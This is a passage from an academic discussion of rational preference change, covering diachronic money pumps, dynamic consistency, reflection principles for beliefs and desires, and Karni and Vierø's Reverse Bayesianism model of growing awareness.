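On each day, accepting that day's offer is worth €9 more to her than refusing it, whatever she does on the other day. She therefore accepts both offers and pays €2 to have the bookings she started with. Foresight does not help her, because refusing on Monday would not stop Tuesday's offer. Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, credits this device to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who used it to defend a Dutch book strategy against people who plan to update their beliefs in some way other than conditionalisation.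 Rabinowicz extends it to people who violate the reflection principle, which requires present attitudes to match those one expects to have later.

The dealer now knows no more than the traveller, who can foresee the loss she brings on herself. If any money pump can show that changing one's preferences is irrational, this version should.

### Two stages or two people

The figures in the last table have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if neither had. The two columns usually belong to different people, so we could give the Monday column to a wife who prefers Cardiff and the Tuesday column to her husband, who prefers Amsterdam. They share a bank account and a set of bookings, and either can change the bookings without asking the other. The dealer can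 take €2 from them in the same way.

Rabinowicz uses an example of this kind, drawing on David Christensen's work on Dutch books. In his version, the wife prefers *y* to *x* and *x* to *z*, while her husband prefers *z* to *y*. She pays to swap *x* for *y*, he pays to swap *y* for *z*, and she pays to swap *z* for *x*. They end up with what they started with and less money, though neither has cyclic preferences. The couple would benefit from talking to each other before spending money, but we would not conclude that either is irrational, or that the husband ought to share his wife's preferences.

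One might reply that the traveller is one person and should be more unified than a couple. She will be short of money on Tuesday, which gives her a reason on Monday to avoid the loss. But the couple also have a reason to avoid losing money, and they can act on it by coordinating their decisions while their tastes still differ. If one person must keep the same ranking from day to day, the couple are no counterexample. But the money pump was meant to establish that diachronic norm, so the argument cannot assume it.

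Rabinowicz also uses the couple to defend people with cyclic preferences, since he sees no essential difference between a family whose members decide separately and one person who decides at different times. But the comparison fits the traveller better than it fits the professor, because her Monday and Tuesday rankings conflict, while he makes all three trades with the same set of preferences.

Isaac Levi (2002), in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books*, argues that such arguments fail to show that preferences must be acyclic or that people must conditionalise. According to Rabinowicz, Levi's main point concerns the options an agent has at each moment. If someone is offered several bets at once and accepts a package that is bound to lose, she has chosen an option that is worse, whatever happens, than refusing them all. The traveller never does this, because on Monday she can only predict what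 she will do on Tuesday, so refusing both offers is not among her options. Accepting is the better of the two options she has. In Levi's terms, she pays a tax on having such preferences. Changing her preferences just to avoid the tax would be like the fox deciding that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour.

Rabinowicz agrees that this is true of the traveller as described. But he asks us to suppose that she could settle both decisions on Monday and never does, because she always deals with offers one at a time. She could then refuse both offers, but she still loses €2. He concludes that people can exploit her only because she decides piecemeal. In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* he therefore reads money pumps as advising that anyone who makes decisions one by one should satisfy the requirement. Levi later replied that if she could consider the whole package, it is irrational of her not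 to, so the fault lies in how she deliberates. Rabinowicz thinks this is too demanding, since everyone leaves some available options unconsidered.

Neither position implies that the traveller must keep her Monday ranking. If Levi is right, her preferences are not at fault. If Rabinowicz is right, she has a practical reason to avoid combining changing preferences with piecemeal decisions. She usually can't stop her preferences from changing just by deciding to, so it may be easier for her to settle both trades at once. Thoma similarly argues that the standard requirements of decision theory bind only people who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations.

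*Money-Pump Arguments* answers objections like Levi's by locating the fault in the professor's preferences. It concedes that his first choice may be rational given those preferences, but argues that their cyclic structure stops him from reaching the better result. The traveller's change of ranking similarly stops her from keeping her bookings without paying, but that alone does not make the change a fault. A disagreement in taste has the same effect on the couple, and we do not call that a fault. The book does not extend its answer to changing preferences.

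### Outcomes with dates

Some apparent changes of preference disappear once we specify when the agent has each item. Suppose a hiker wants a sun hat by day and a lamp by night. A stallholder lends her one at a time and charges €1 for each exchange. She swaps the lamp for the hat every morning and swaps back every evening, so she pays €2 a day for as long as the hike lasts and has the same lamp each night.

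Nobody is exploiting her, because at every moment she prefers having the hat by day and the lamp by night, even at €2 a day, to having the lamp day and night. Her preferences seem to change only if we describe what she ranks as "the hat" and "the lamp", without saying when she has each. Perhaps every supposed victim of the swap pump has a stable preference like hers, for A at one time and B at another.

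The traveller's case is different because she does not use the Cardiff ticket between Monday and Tuesday. Both tickets are for the same week in June. On Monday she would rather spend that week in Cardiff, but on Tuesday she prefers Amsterdam. Adding the date of the trip to each outcome does not remove this reversal.

A defender could add her later wishes to the outcomes as well. Perhaps she has wanted all along to spend the week in whichever city she will prefer by then. In that case her underlying preference is stable, and on Monday she only guessed wrong about her future tastes. We can test this by asking what she would do if she knew on Monday that she was about to change her mind. If she wants to go wherever she will prefer by then, she will keep the Amsterdam ticket without regret. If she would pay extra for a Cardiff ticket that nobody can exchange, her preference on Monday conflicts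 with the one she will have on Tuesday.

With even finer descriptions we could make any loss disappear. The professor might say that he prefers the associate professorship to "the full professorship that I paid for when I could have kept it for free", and so refuse to pay. *Money-Pump Arguments* points out that if there is no limit on such descriptions, any series of choices is compatible with any requirement of rationality. It proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. The hiker's outcomes clearly differ under this rule, because having a hat at noon is not the same as having one at midnight. The traveller's case is less clear. If she enjoyed an evening of looking forward to Cardiff and thinks it was worth €2, she may not have lost anything. To rule this out, we would need a view about what a rational person may care about, and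 the axioms of preference do not provide one.

### Dynamic consistency

The traveller violates *dynamic consistency*, a requirement that can be stated without mentioning a dealer. It means preferring, when a later choice arrives, what one earlier preferred to do if it arrived. In the original example with one ticket, on Monday she prefers to keep a Cardiff ticket if she holds one on Tuesday and is offered an exchange. By her Monday ranking, keeping it is worth 9 and exchanging it is worth −2. When the offer comes, keeping it is worth −1 and exchanging it is worth 8, so she prefers to exchange it.

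Dynamic consistency allows preferences to change when new information arrives. Suppose the traveller knows on Monday that Tuesday's forecast may predict storms over Cardiff. She prefers to exchange the ticket if the forecast predicts storms and to keep it otherwise. If it predicts storms and she exchanges the ticket, her ranking of the two cities has reversed, but she is doing what she preferred on Monday to do in that situation.

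The requirement compares an agent's earlier and later preferences about the same choice, so it applies only to choices she was able to foresee, at least as possibilities. Decision trees easily meet this condition because the theorist lists every later choice and everything the agent might learn before making it. But a person who comes to consider a new possibility has reached a point that was not on her tree.

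The conservationist is in this position. Suppose she has hired a crew to pull up the cactus, and she trades the contract for a crate of moths. Then it occurs to her that the moths might eat native plants, and she wants to trade them back for the contract. She could have foreseen on Monday that the supplier might offer to take the moths back, and if asked, she would have said she would refuse. So in one sense she has been inconsistent.

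But if the offer alone settles whether two choices are the same, the traveller who heard about the storms was inconsistent too. On Monday she might well have said that she would refuse to exchange her Cardiff ticket. We count her as consistent because we describe Tuesday's choice more fully, as one she makes after hearing the forecast. We can likewise describe the conservationist's choice as whether to return the moths, having realised that they may eat native plants. She had no preference about that on Monday, because she had not thought of it, so her new preference does not contradict an earlier one.

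### A revision nobody foresaw

The supplier can still make money from the conservationist. On the earlier scale, she valued releasing the moths at 0.25 and pulling up plants at 0. Suppose each exchange costs her 0.01. She pays to exchange her crew for the moths. After thinking about native plants, she values releasing the moths at −1, so she pays again to exchange them for her crew. She has her crew again and is 0.02 worse off than if she had never dealt with the supplier.

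She could have avoided the second payment by keeping her preference for the moths. She would have saved 0.01 but released an insect whose release she now values at 1 less than pulling up plants. She cannot recover the first payment. Given her current preferences, she is right to make the second, and on Monday she had no reason not to make the first.

Her case also doesn't meet the conditions that defenders of money pumps set. *Money-Pump Arguments* requires the victim to know in advance what decision problem she faces. The conservationist did not know this, because her problem included a possible result she had never considered. If the supplier hadn't considered it either, he could not have planned to profit from her change of mind. Even the scheme with two weeks of holiday works on the traveller only because she can predict her reversal and knows what the dealer will offer afterwards.

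Planning for a change of mind does not help her either. If she is sophisticated, she chooses based on what she expects to do later, but she expected to release the moths. If she is resolute, she sticks to her plan, but she made it without considering native plants, so sticking to it now would mean ignoring them. McClennen's idea of a compromise between earlier and later selves requires her to know on Monday roughly what she will want on Tuesday.

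If the supplier knew about the danger all along, he could sell her the moths, mention the native plants the next day, and charge her to take the moths back. This would work on almost anyone who cares about native plants and had not thought of the danger. He profits because he knew of a possibility she had overlooked, so the scheme fails Rabinowicz's condition that the exploiter know no more than the agent. We would blame him for keeping quiet, not ask her to go on preferring the moths.

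So no version of the money pump restricts what an agent may come to prefer after a revision that neither she nor anyone trading with her foresaw. But if she knows that new possibilities often occur to her just after she buys something, she can foresee that she may change her mind, though not why. This gives her a reason to wait before buying, to pay for the right to return the moths, or perhaps in some cases to bind herself in advance, but not to keep preferring the moths once she has thought about the native plants.

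## Reflection principles for desires

If the traveller knows on Monday that she will prefer Amsterdam by Tuesday, perhaps she should prefer it already. People often treat their beliefs this way. Someone who knew that tomorrow's evidence would convince her that a painting was a forgery would have good reason to doubt its authenticity today. A *reflection principle* requires people to match their current attitudes to the ones they expect to have. If a sound principle of this kind exists for desires, the traveller violates it when she foresees her own reversal, whether or not a dealer is waiting to exploit her.

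### Reflection for beliefs

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the original Reflection principle in 1984. Let P₁ be a person's credences now and P₂ her credences at some later time. Then for any proposition A and any number x,

P₁(A | P₂(A) = x) = x.

Supposing that she will later believe A to degree x, the agent should believe A to degree x now. Her present credence should therefore equal the average of her possible later credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. For example, if she thinks she is equally likely to later have a credence of 0.4 or 0.8, her credence now should be 0.6.

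Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book strategy, which Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sets out in general form. To see how it works, suppose a bride is wondering on Wednesday whether it will rain on Saturday. She thinks there is a 0.5 chance that her credence in rain will be 0.4 on Friday. On the supposition that it will be, her credence in rain is now 0.6, although Reflection requires 0.4. A bookmaker offers her these bets:

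- On Wednesday she pays 60 cents for a ticket worth €1 if it rains. If her credence on Friday is not 0.4, the bookmaker takes the ticket back and refunds her.
- Also on Wednesday, she makes a side bet that pays her 10 cents if her credence on Friday is 0.4 and costs her 10 cents if it is not.
- On Friday, if her credence is 0.4, she sells the bookmaker a ticket for 40 cents and must pay him €1 if it rains.

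Each bet is fair by her credences when she makes it. Together they have these results, in euros:

| | Ticket bought | Side bet | Ticket sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday credence 0.4, rain | +0.40 | +0.10 | −0.60 | −0.10 |
| Friday credence 0.4, no rain | −0.60 | +0.10 | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| Any other Friday credence | 0 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |

If her credence turns out to be 0.4, she has bought a ticket for 60 cents and sold an identical one for 40, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. The side bet gives her back 10 cents in that case and costs her 10 cents otherwise. If she had followed Reflection, she would have paid only 40 cents for the first ticket, and the bookmaker could not have made a profit this way.

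### Distrusting one's later self

Reflection is a bad rule for people who expect their judgement to get worse. Briggs discusses David Christensen's example of a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you are about to take LSQ, Reflection requires you to be 99% confident now that you can fly. In another example, from William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti and expect to forget it. Later you will remember only that you have spaghetti for dinner 10% of the time. Reflection requires you to be only 10% confident now that you are eating spaghetti, even though the plate is in front of you.

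A bookmaker can still exploit people in these cases. Before you take LSQ, he gives you one cent for a ticket that pays €1 if you can fly. After you take it, he sells the ticket back to you for 99 cents. You are certain to lose 98 cents, but it would be absurd to avoid the loss by believing today that you can fly.

Briggs therefore limits the principle to people who are certain that they will conditionalise on true evidence. Anyone else should allow for the error they expect. For example, suppose you are 90% sure that a magician knows how a fair coin landed, and you know that he will completely convince you of whatever he reports. If he doesn't know, he guesses, and is right half the time. Your current credence in heads, given that you will become certain of heads, should be 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, rather than 1.

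Briggs argues that the Dutch book reveals *self-doubt*, the suspicion that one has, or will have, incoherent beliefs, and that self-doubt is different from incoherence. To distinguish them, Briggs takes the bets a person actually makes and asks how they would turn out in every possible situation, including those in which she would have had different credences. If the bride's credence on Friday is not 0.4, she has made only Wednesday's two bets and loses 10 cents. She loses only because of what she comes to believe, since the same two bets would have gained her 50 cents if her credence had been 0.4 and it had rained.

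The bets against an agent who fails to conditionalise lose in every situation Briggs considers. The contrast with Reflection depends on assuming that the agent cannot mistake her evidence. If the agent learns E, Briggs considers only situations in which E is true, but lets the agent's credences vary. Given that assumption, failing to conditionalise is incoherent, while violating Reflection only means suspecting that one will fail to conditionalise. Someone about to take LSQ ought to suspect this.

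Other work rejects the Dutch book argument for Reflection on different grounds. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (2014) finds that the argument fails under a different account of what a Dutch book is, which also leaves some doubt about the argument for conditionalisation. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that people who violate Reflection do not face a sure loss, properly defined. Van Fraassen (1995) had already stopped relying on the argument and defended a more general principle without Dutch books.

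### Two principles for desires

Wolfgang Schwarz (2008), in *Desire Reflection*, compares two ways of extending Reflection to desires. Let D₁(A) be how desirable A is to someone now and D₂(A) how desirable it will be to her later. The *conditional principle* copies van Fraassen's formula:

D₁(A | D₂(A) = x) = x.

The desirability of A given B is just the desirability of A and B being true together. The *expectation principle* requires the present desirability of A to equal the average of its possible later desirabilities, weighted by their present probabilities:

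D₁(A) = Σₓ x · P₁(D₂(A) = x).

For beliefs, the conditional version of Reflection implies the expectation version. Schwarz uses a lottery to show that this doesn't hold for desires. Mary can buy a ticket for $1, which gives her a 50% chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't buy one, an administrative error still gives her a 0.0001 chance of winning. She sensibly prefers to buy because, measured in dollars, buying is worth 0.5 × 999 + 0.5 × (−1) = 499 and not buying is worth 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.10.

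Later, when Mary learns whether she won, she has forgotten whether she bought a ticket. If she won, having bought a ticket is worth 999 to her and not having bought one is worth 1,000. If she lost, the figures are −1 and 0. Either way she will hope that she didn't buy a ticket, and she can foresee this when she decides to buy one.

Suppose she is nearly sure at the outset that she will buy. She then has about an even chance of winning, so she expects not buying to be worth about 500 to her later, although it is worth only 0.10 now. She violates the expectation principle, and a different scale would not help, because she will rank not buying above buying whatever she learns. Any average of her later desirabilities will therefore be higher for not buying, whereas she now ranks buying higher.

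But she satisfies the conditional principle. Not buying will be worth 1,000 to her later only if she wins. So supposing that it will be worth 1,000 means supposing that she wins, and winning without buying a ticket is already worth 1,000 to her.

### Why desirabilities do not average in the same way

The probability of A is an average of its probabilities given each piece of news X that might arrive, weighted by how likely that news is: P(A) = Σ P(A | X) · P(X). In Jeffrey's averaging formula for desirability, by contrast, the weights depend on A:

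D(A) = Σ D(A ∧ X) · P(X | A).

To evaluate not buying, Mary weights winning by her chance of winning if she doesn't buy, which is 0.0001. The expectation principle instead uses her overall chance of winning, which is about a half because she expects to buy.

The two sets of weights agree when an option has no bearing on the news. Suppose a trip to Cardiff is worth 10 to the traveller if the weather is dry and 0 if there are storms, and she will learn which to expect from tomorrow's forecast. She thinks there is a 0.3 chance that it will predict storms, whether or not she books. The trip is therefore worth 7 to her now, and its expected desirability tomorrow is also 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. She satisfies the expectation principle even though she knows the forecast may reverse her ranking of Cardiff and Amsterdam.

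### Foreseeing regret

Frank Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, defends the expectation principle under the name Desire Reflection. He derives it from a maxim he names after the singer Edith Piaf, which says that if you are rational, you should never be able to predict that you will regret your decision. The principle allows tastes to change, so you may like bananas better today and know that you will like oranges better tomorrow. But it forbids you to prefer today that you get a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning you will prefer an orange for that lunch.

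The traveller violates Desire Reflection if she knows on Monday that she will change her mind about the week in June. Arntzenius supports the principle with a money pump like the one used against her. He concedes that foresight might protect the victim but still finds foreseeable reversals deeply worrying.

Arntzenius's main argument needs only *Weak Desire Reflection*, which says that conditionalising on evidence should not by itself produce a violation of Desire Reflection. To defend this, he imagines a friend who starts with the same beliefs and utilities as you and then learns more. She can't tell you what she learned, but she can advise you what to do. You should follow her advice, and Arntzenius thinks you should likewise trust a later self who differs from you only in having more information. The argument depends on the friend sharing your utilities. If she knows more about restaurants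 but, unlike you, hates spicy food, you could reasonably ignore her advice to avoid the curry.

Arntzenius uses the weak principle against *evidential decision theory*, which evaluates an act by how good the news of having performed it would be. In his version of Newcomb's problem, a woman can take a closed box alone or with another box that contains $1. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $10 in the closed box if he expected her to take only that box, and nothing if he expected her to take both. On the evidential theory, taking only the closed box is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and taking both is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. But if she sees inside the closed box, taking both will be worth $1 more, whatever she finds. Arntzenius concludes that evidential decision theory is unsatisfactory. *Causal decision theory*, which evaluates an act by what it is likely to bring about, recommends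 taking both boxes before and after she looks.

Schwarz thinks the lottery has the same structure without the predictor, and since Mary seems perfectly rational, he rejects the expectation principle instead. But the predictor has filled the closed box before the woman chooses, whereas buying a lottery ticket affects whether Mary wins. Suppose Mary wins and thinks she probably bought a ticket. News that she hadn't would be good, since she would have the same prize and an extra dollar. But she should not think she would have done better by not buying, because then she would almost certainly have won nothing. The lottery therefore refutes the expectation principle for Jeffrey's desirabilities, but not for a causal measure of how good an act is. Arntzenius shows that causal decision theorists can satisfy the weak principle for any information they could get before acting.

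James Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, accepts Weak Desire Reflection but denies that it forbids choices one foresees regretting. He discusses a case based on Andy Egan's work in which you have a chance to shoot a despot. Hitting him has a utility of 10, missing him −30 because he will become more brutal, and not shooting 0. Some people have a brain lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but makes them miss. Most people without the lesion can't bring themselves to shoot, but they would hit him if they did. Deciding to shoot is therefore evidence that you will miss, and deciding not to shoot is evidence that you would have hit him, so you will regret either decision.

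Joyce argues that you should first take account of what your inclinations indicate about the lesion. Once your beliefs settle, you will think there is a 25% chance that you have it. Shooting is then worth 0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 10 = 0, the same as not shooting, so either choice is rational. You know you will regret your choice, but not that your regret will be warranted. By your present beliefs, there is a 25% chance that shooting is the mistake and a 75% chance that not shooting is. Joyce thinks expected regret matters only through its effect on present expected utilities, so once you have calculated those correctly, it gives you no further reason against either choice.

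### From beliefs to desires

The lottery is not a counterexample to the conditional principle, which Schwarz derives from Reflection for beliefs. He assumes that any change in your desires will be a rational response to evidence, not the result of something like a knock on the head.

1. Suppose you know that A will have a desirability of x for you tomorrow.
2. List the pieces of evidence you might get by then, exactly one of which you will get. Pick out those on which A already has a desirability of x, so that D₁(A | i) = x for each such piece of evidence i. Let E be the proposition that one of these is true.
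3. Since A will have a desirability of x tomorrow, you will have learned one of the pieces of evidence in E. So you know now that you will be certain of E tomorrow.
4. By Reflection for beliefs, you should be certain of E now.
5. A has a desirability of x given each piece of evidence in E, so it has a desirability of x given E.
6. Since you should be certain of E, A should have a desirability of x for you now.

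The weights that caused trouble in the lottery don't matter in step 5, because any weighted average of equal numbers is that same number.

Step 3 relies on the assumption that values stay fixed. On this assumption, if you learn i, the desirability of A tomorrow will equal its desirability today on the supposition of i, or D₂(A) = D₁(A | i). This is much like Bradley's rigidity condition. It holds if you change only your beliefs, but it can fail if your fundamental preferences change too.

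The outgoing person described earlier loses her taste for company when a letter tells her that someone she loves has died. She may now want to go to a party next month even on the supposition that she will receive such a letter. After reading it she won't want to go, although she has updated her beliefs perfectly. The traveller's desires violate the conditional principle even without new information, if she expects to learn nothing by Tuesday and knows that her ranking will reverse. Her credences can stay the same and satisfy Reflection for beliefs.

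(Someone who expects to stop enjoying parties may have a good reason not to accept an invitation. If she wants to go only to parties she will enjoy, that reason comes from her present preferences together with a belief about her future tastes. She does not have to start disliking parties now.)

Schwarz's argument therefore cannot show that fundamental preferences ought to stay fixed, since it assumes that they do. The claim that a change in them is always like a knock on the head, and that a rational person does not undergo one, would itself need an argument. Briggs's diagnosis does not supply one. If the bride expects her credence to change without good evidence, she expects to violate conditionalisation, which Briggs has separate grounds for treating as a norm, but we have not yet found a norm against the change of taste that the traveller expects.

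Even if everyone had to satisfy the conditional principle, the traveller would not have to keep her Monday ranking. She could satisfy the principle by switching her preference to Amsterdam on Monday, as soon as she learned what she would want on Tuesday. The principle is a synchronic norm because it relates her Monday desires to her Monday beliefs about Tuesday. If her preferences reverse without warning, she need not have violated it on either day.

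The conservationist's discovery creates a different problem at step 2. She could not have listed every piece of evidence she might get, because she had not thought of the danger to native plants, so the argument has no earlier desirability to compare with her later view. (For people who expect to think of new possibilities, Steele and Stefánsson propose a separate principle, Awareness Reflection.)

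### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often use their expected preferences to make decisions. Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires*, describes deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realises that she will be glad if she works, and concludes that she should. This seems sensible, but the same reasoning can lead to bad decisions. A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a child can correctly predict that she would love the child and be glad she had it, but she still ought to wait.

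Harman considers a principle that would justify this kind of reasoning. According to the principle, someone should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she will then be in no worse a position to know the facts or judge what is valuable. These conditions exclude preferences caused by drugs or misleading evidence, but the fourteen-year-old who has decided to conceive meets them. As a mother, she could reasonably prefer that her child exist, even while recognising that her life would have gone better if she had waited.

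Harman's explanation is that the people we love change over time, and this changes what we can reasonably prefer. The mother loves a particular child, which gives her a reason for her preference that the girl did not have, even if she has learned nothing that the girl did not know. Harman makes a similar argument about parents who decide against treating their baby's deafness and later love the deaf adult their child has become. That example depends on her view, which she acknowledges is controversial, that deafness limits a person's life in ways its benefits do not outweigh.

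In both examples, a fundamental preference changes for a good reason, but the reason does not exist until later. A reflection principle that required people to adopt the later preference early would make them do so without the reason. Harman thinks her reasoning about the paper is sound because she will be glad she worked only if working is the better choice, so her gladness is a sign of what she should do. The strength of the gladness can also mislead. A mother of four who can barely support her family may know that a fifth child would leave them all worse off, and also that she would be far more intensely glad to have had the child than to have avoided the hardship.

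The philosopher Brian Hedden objects to reflection principles for preferences because what a person will prefer later can depend on what she chooses now. If a fourteen-year-old conceived a child, she would later be glad she had, but if she waited and had a different child in her twenties, she would be glad she had waited. Her later preferences therefore support whichever choice she makes.

Suppose, for illustration, that conceiving now will seem 10 units better to her than waiting if she conceives, and 10 units worse if she waits. If *q* is her present probability that she will conceive, she expects the later difference to be

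10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10.

The expectation principle then requires her to prefer whichever option, conceiving or waiting, she thinks she will probably choose. It can't help her decide, because she would have to predict her decision before she could apply the principle.

Harman agrees that this is a problem but thinks there is another. She argues that it would be unreasonable for the girl to conceive now, however glad she would be afterwards, so the fact that the girl will be glad either way does not even show that both choices are reasonable.

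Hedden's objection does not apply to the traveller, who will prefer Amsterdam on Tuesday whichever ticket she buys on Monday. For cases like this, Harman considers the principle that you should do something if you will reasonably prefer to have done it whether or not you do it. This principle would favour Amsterdam, so it does not support keeping the Monday ranking. Harman leaves open whether the principle is true, but another of her examples seems to count against it.

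In an example from Derek Parfit, a patient can have a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday, and on Thursday she sensibly chooses Sunday. On Sunday morning she will wish she had chosen Saturday, because the pain would then be over. If she had chosen Saturday, she would be glad she had. Harman thinks this preference is reasonable, because it can be reasonable to care more about future pain than past pain. But it would be strange to tell the patient on Thursday that she should therefore choose the more painful operation. By Monday, when the pain would be over either way, she may well be glad she chose the less painful one. On Thursday she can foresee both preferences, but she cannot choose in line with both.

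## Economic models that carry preferences across growing awareness

Money pumps and reflection principles constrain people who can foresee how their minds might change, but the conservationist could not foresee this. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø connect an agent's earlier and later preferences without relying on what she expected. In their model, an agent has a separate preference ranking for each level of awareness, and further axioms link the rankings. If rationality requires those linking axioms, then after a discovery ≽₂ must be related to ≽₁ in the way they specify.

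### A ranking for each level of awareness

The model starts with a finite set of acts the agent could perform and a finite set of consequences she has thought of. A state specifies which consequence each act would have, so two acts and two consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine, while discovering a third act instead raises it to eight.

The renter from the earlier example can rent or buy. At first she thinks of three consequences: keeping the flat at no more than her present rent, keeping it at a higher rent, and owning a home. That makes nine conceivable states, but she considers only two of them possible. In both, buying leads to owning a home, while renting leads to the lower rent in one and the higher rent in the other. When she realises that the landlord might sell, homelessness becomes a fourth consequence. There are now sixteen conceivable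 states, of which she considers three possible.

Her preferences cover every way of assigning lotteries over consequences to states, including many "acts" that nobody could perform. These acts are functions on nine states before the discovery and on sixteen afterwards. She cannot simply keep her old ranking, because it covers only functions on the original nine states.

Karni and Vierø distinguish the discovery of new consequences, new acts, and new links between familiar acts and consequences. Syphilis was a new consequence for Europeans after the voyages to the Americas. The nuclear chain reaction was a new act, though people already knew about its consequences, electricity and explosions. An example of a new link is the discovery that putting bowls of water under hospital beds could spread yellow fever. French doctors in Panama had stood the bed legs in the bowls to keep ants away, without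 suspecting that the mosquitoes breeding there spread the disease.

### Invariant risk preferences

At each level of awareness, the agent's preferences satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility theory, which are all synchronic. The axiom of *invariant risk preferences* links one level to another. It requires her ranking of lotteries to be the same whichever set of acts she is considering:

p ≽ q if and only if p ≽′ q, for all p, q ∈ Δ(C ∩ C′).

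Here ≽ is her ranking when she is aware of the consequences C, ≽′ is her ranking when she is aware of C′, and Δ(C ∩ C′) is the set of lotteries over the consequences in both C and C′.

The renter values the lower rent at 14, owning a home at 10 and the higher rent at 8. She is therefore indifferent between owning a home and a lottery with a ⅓ chance of the lower rent and a ⅔ chance of the higher one. The axiom requires her to stay indifferent after it occurs to her that the landlord might sell. Because the lottery's probabilities are given, her opinion of the landlord makes no difference. The axiom is the model's closest equivalent to requiring that fundamental preferences stay fixed.

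Invariant risk preferences is also a diachronic condition. Nobody has two levels of awareness at once, so if both rankings are hers, she holds them at different times. Suppose the thought of a sale makes renting less appealing to her, and she now needs a ⅔ chance of the lower rent to find the lottery as good as owning a home. Her old and new rankings can each satisfy every synchronic axiom, but together they violate invariant risk preferences.

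The axiom treats similar changes of taste differently. Suppose that on the night the traveller reversed her ranking of the three cities, she also heard for the first time that she could travel by ferry. She has discovered a new act with the same consequences, so the axiom forbids the reversal. If she heard nothing new, the model has only one ranking for her level of awareness, so it cannot represent the reversal. It would be strange if hearing about a ferry made her irrational. Extending the axiom to cover both cases would just assert that fundamental preferences must not change.

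Karni and Vierø explain that the axiom gives the agent the same attitude to risk at every level of awareness. They also point out that their theory can predict part of what people will do after a surprise, and that an agent can still use her old picture of the world as a guide in the new one. Like Stigler and Becker's reasons for assuming stable tastes, these are good reasons for an economist to use the model, but they do not show that a person who violates the axiom has made a mistake.

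Some violations seem harmless. For example, someone who has always preferred instant coffee to tea might taste fresh coffee for the first time, and from then on find instant coffee unpleasant and prefer tea to it. Discovering a new consequence has changed how she ranks two old ones. She had drunk instant coffee for years and knew how it tasted, so it is hard to say that she has corrected a false belief about it.

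The axiom applies only to consequences that the agent recognises at both levels of awareness. When the renter divides "she buys" according to interest rates, the undivided outcome is no longer among her consequences, so the axiom does not restrict how she values its parts. It also does not restrict a believer who has concluded that "obeying God" makes no sense.

### Deriving Reverse Bayesianism

Karni and Vierø add an axiom called *awareness consistency* for discoveries of new consequences. It applies to any two acts f and g defined on the states an agent already considered possible, and to extensions f′ and g′ that also cover the newly possible states. The extensions have the same results as the original acts in the old states and the same results as each other in the new ones. The agent must prefer f′ to g′ after the discovery exactly when she preferred f to g before it.

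For example, the renter gave the lower and higher rents a credence of 0.5 each, so she was indifferent between a prize if she gets the lower rent and the same prize if she gets the higher one. Neither bet pays if the landlord sells, so awareness consistency requires her to stay indifferent after she thinks of a sale. She must therefore still consider the two rents equally likely. If she gives the sale a credence of 0.2, her credence in each rent falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

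The general proof has five steps.

1. The synchronic axioms give the agent a utility function u and a probability function π before the discovery, and u′ and π′ after it.
2. By invariant risk preferences, u and u′ represent the same ranking of lotteries over old consequences, so we can choose a scale on which they agree about those consequences.
3. Since f′ and g′ have the same results in every new state, those states cancel out when we compare them. She prefers f′ to g′ exactly when Σ u(f(s))·π′(s) > Σ u(g(s))·π′(s), where both sums cover only the old states.
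4. By awareness consistency, this must happen exactly when Σ u(f(s))·π(s) > Σ u(g(s))·π(s). So π and π′ lead to the same ranking of all acts on the old states.
5. Only one probability function represents that ranking. If we divide each π′(s) by the total that π′ gives to the old states, we must therefore get π(s).

In the renter's case, 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Reverse Bayesianism requires that π(s)/π(t) = π′(s)/π′(t) for any two old states s and t that she considered possible. When the agent discovers a new act, each old state divides into several, and Karni and Vierø use a similar axiom to preserve the probability ratios between the resulting groups of states.

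Awareness consistency restricts tastes as well as beliefs. If f gives the lottery p in every old state and g gives the lottery q, preferring f to g means preferring p to q. After the discovery, f′ and g′ differ only in the old states, where f′ gives p and g′ gives q. The agent still considers those states possible, so preferring f′ to g′ again means preferring p to q. So when the agent discovers new consequences, awareness consistency already implies invariant risk preferences. Someone who thinks the coffee drinker is rational must reject both axioms as general requirements, even if she likes what they imply about probabilities.

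Karni and Vierø compare awareness consistency to Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a preference between two acts should not depend on states where both have the same result. But an argument for the sure-thing principle does not automatically support awareness consistency, because the sure-thing principle concerns a single ranking of acts, while awareness consistency relates rankings that a person holds at different times.

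### What the model leaves open

The model fixes the relative distances between the utilities of old consequences. It does not fix the utility of a new consequence, which has already proved enough to change the renter's choice, or the probability of the new states. Renting is still worth 11 to her on the supposition that the landlord does not sell. If homelessness is worth −4 and *t* is her credence that he will sell, renting as a whole is now worth

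(1 − *t*) × 11 + *t* × (−4) = 11 − 15*t*.

Buying is worth 10, so she should buy whenever she thinks a sale more than 1/15 likely.

The model does restrict choices between options that the discovery affects equally. Suppose she preferred one lease to another, and both end without compensation if the landlord sells. She should still prefer the first lease after the discovery.

Karni and Vierø deny that leaving the new probabilities open is a serious limitation, since the ordinary Bayesian model doesn't determine an agent's original probabilities either. That is a fair defence, but with the new probabilities left open, the renter's old preferences and all the axioms together may not determine whether she should rent or buy.

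### When the discovery is evidence

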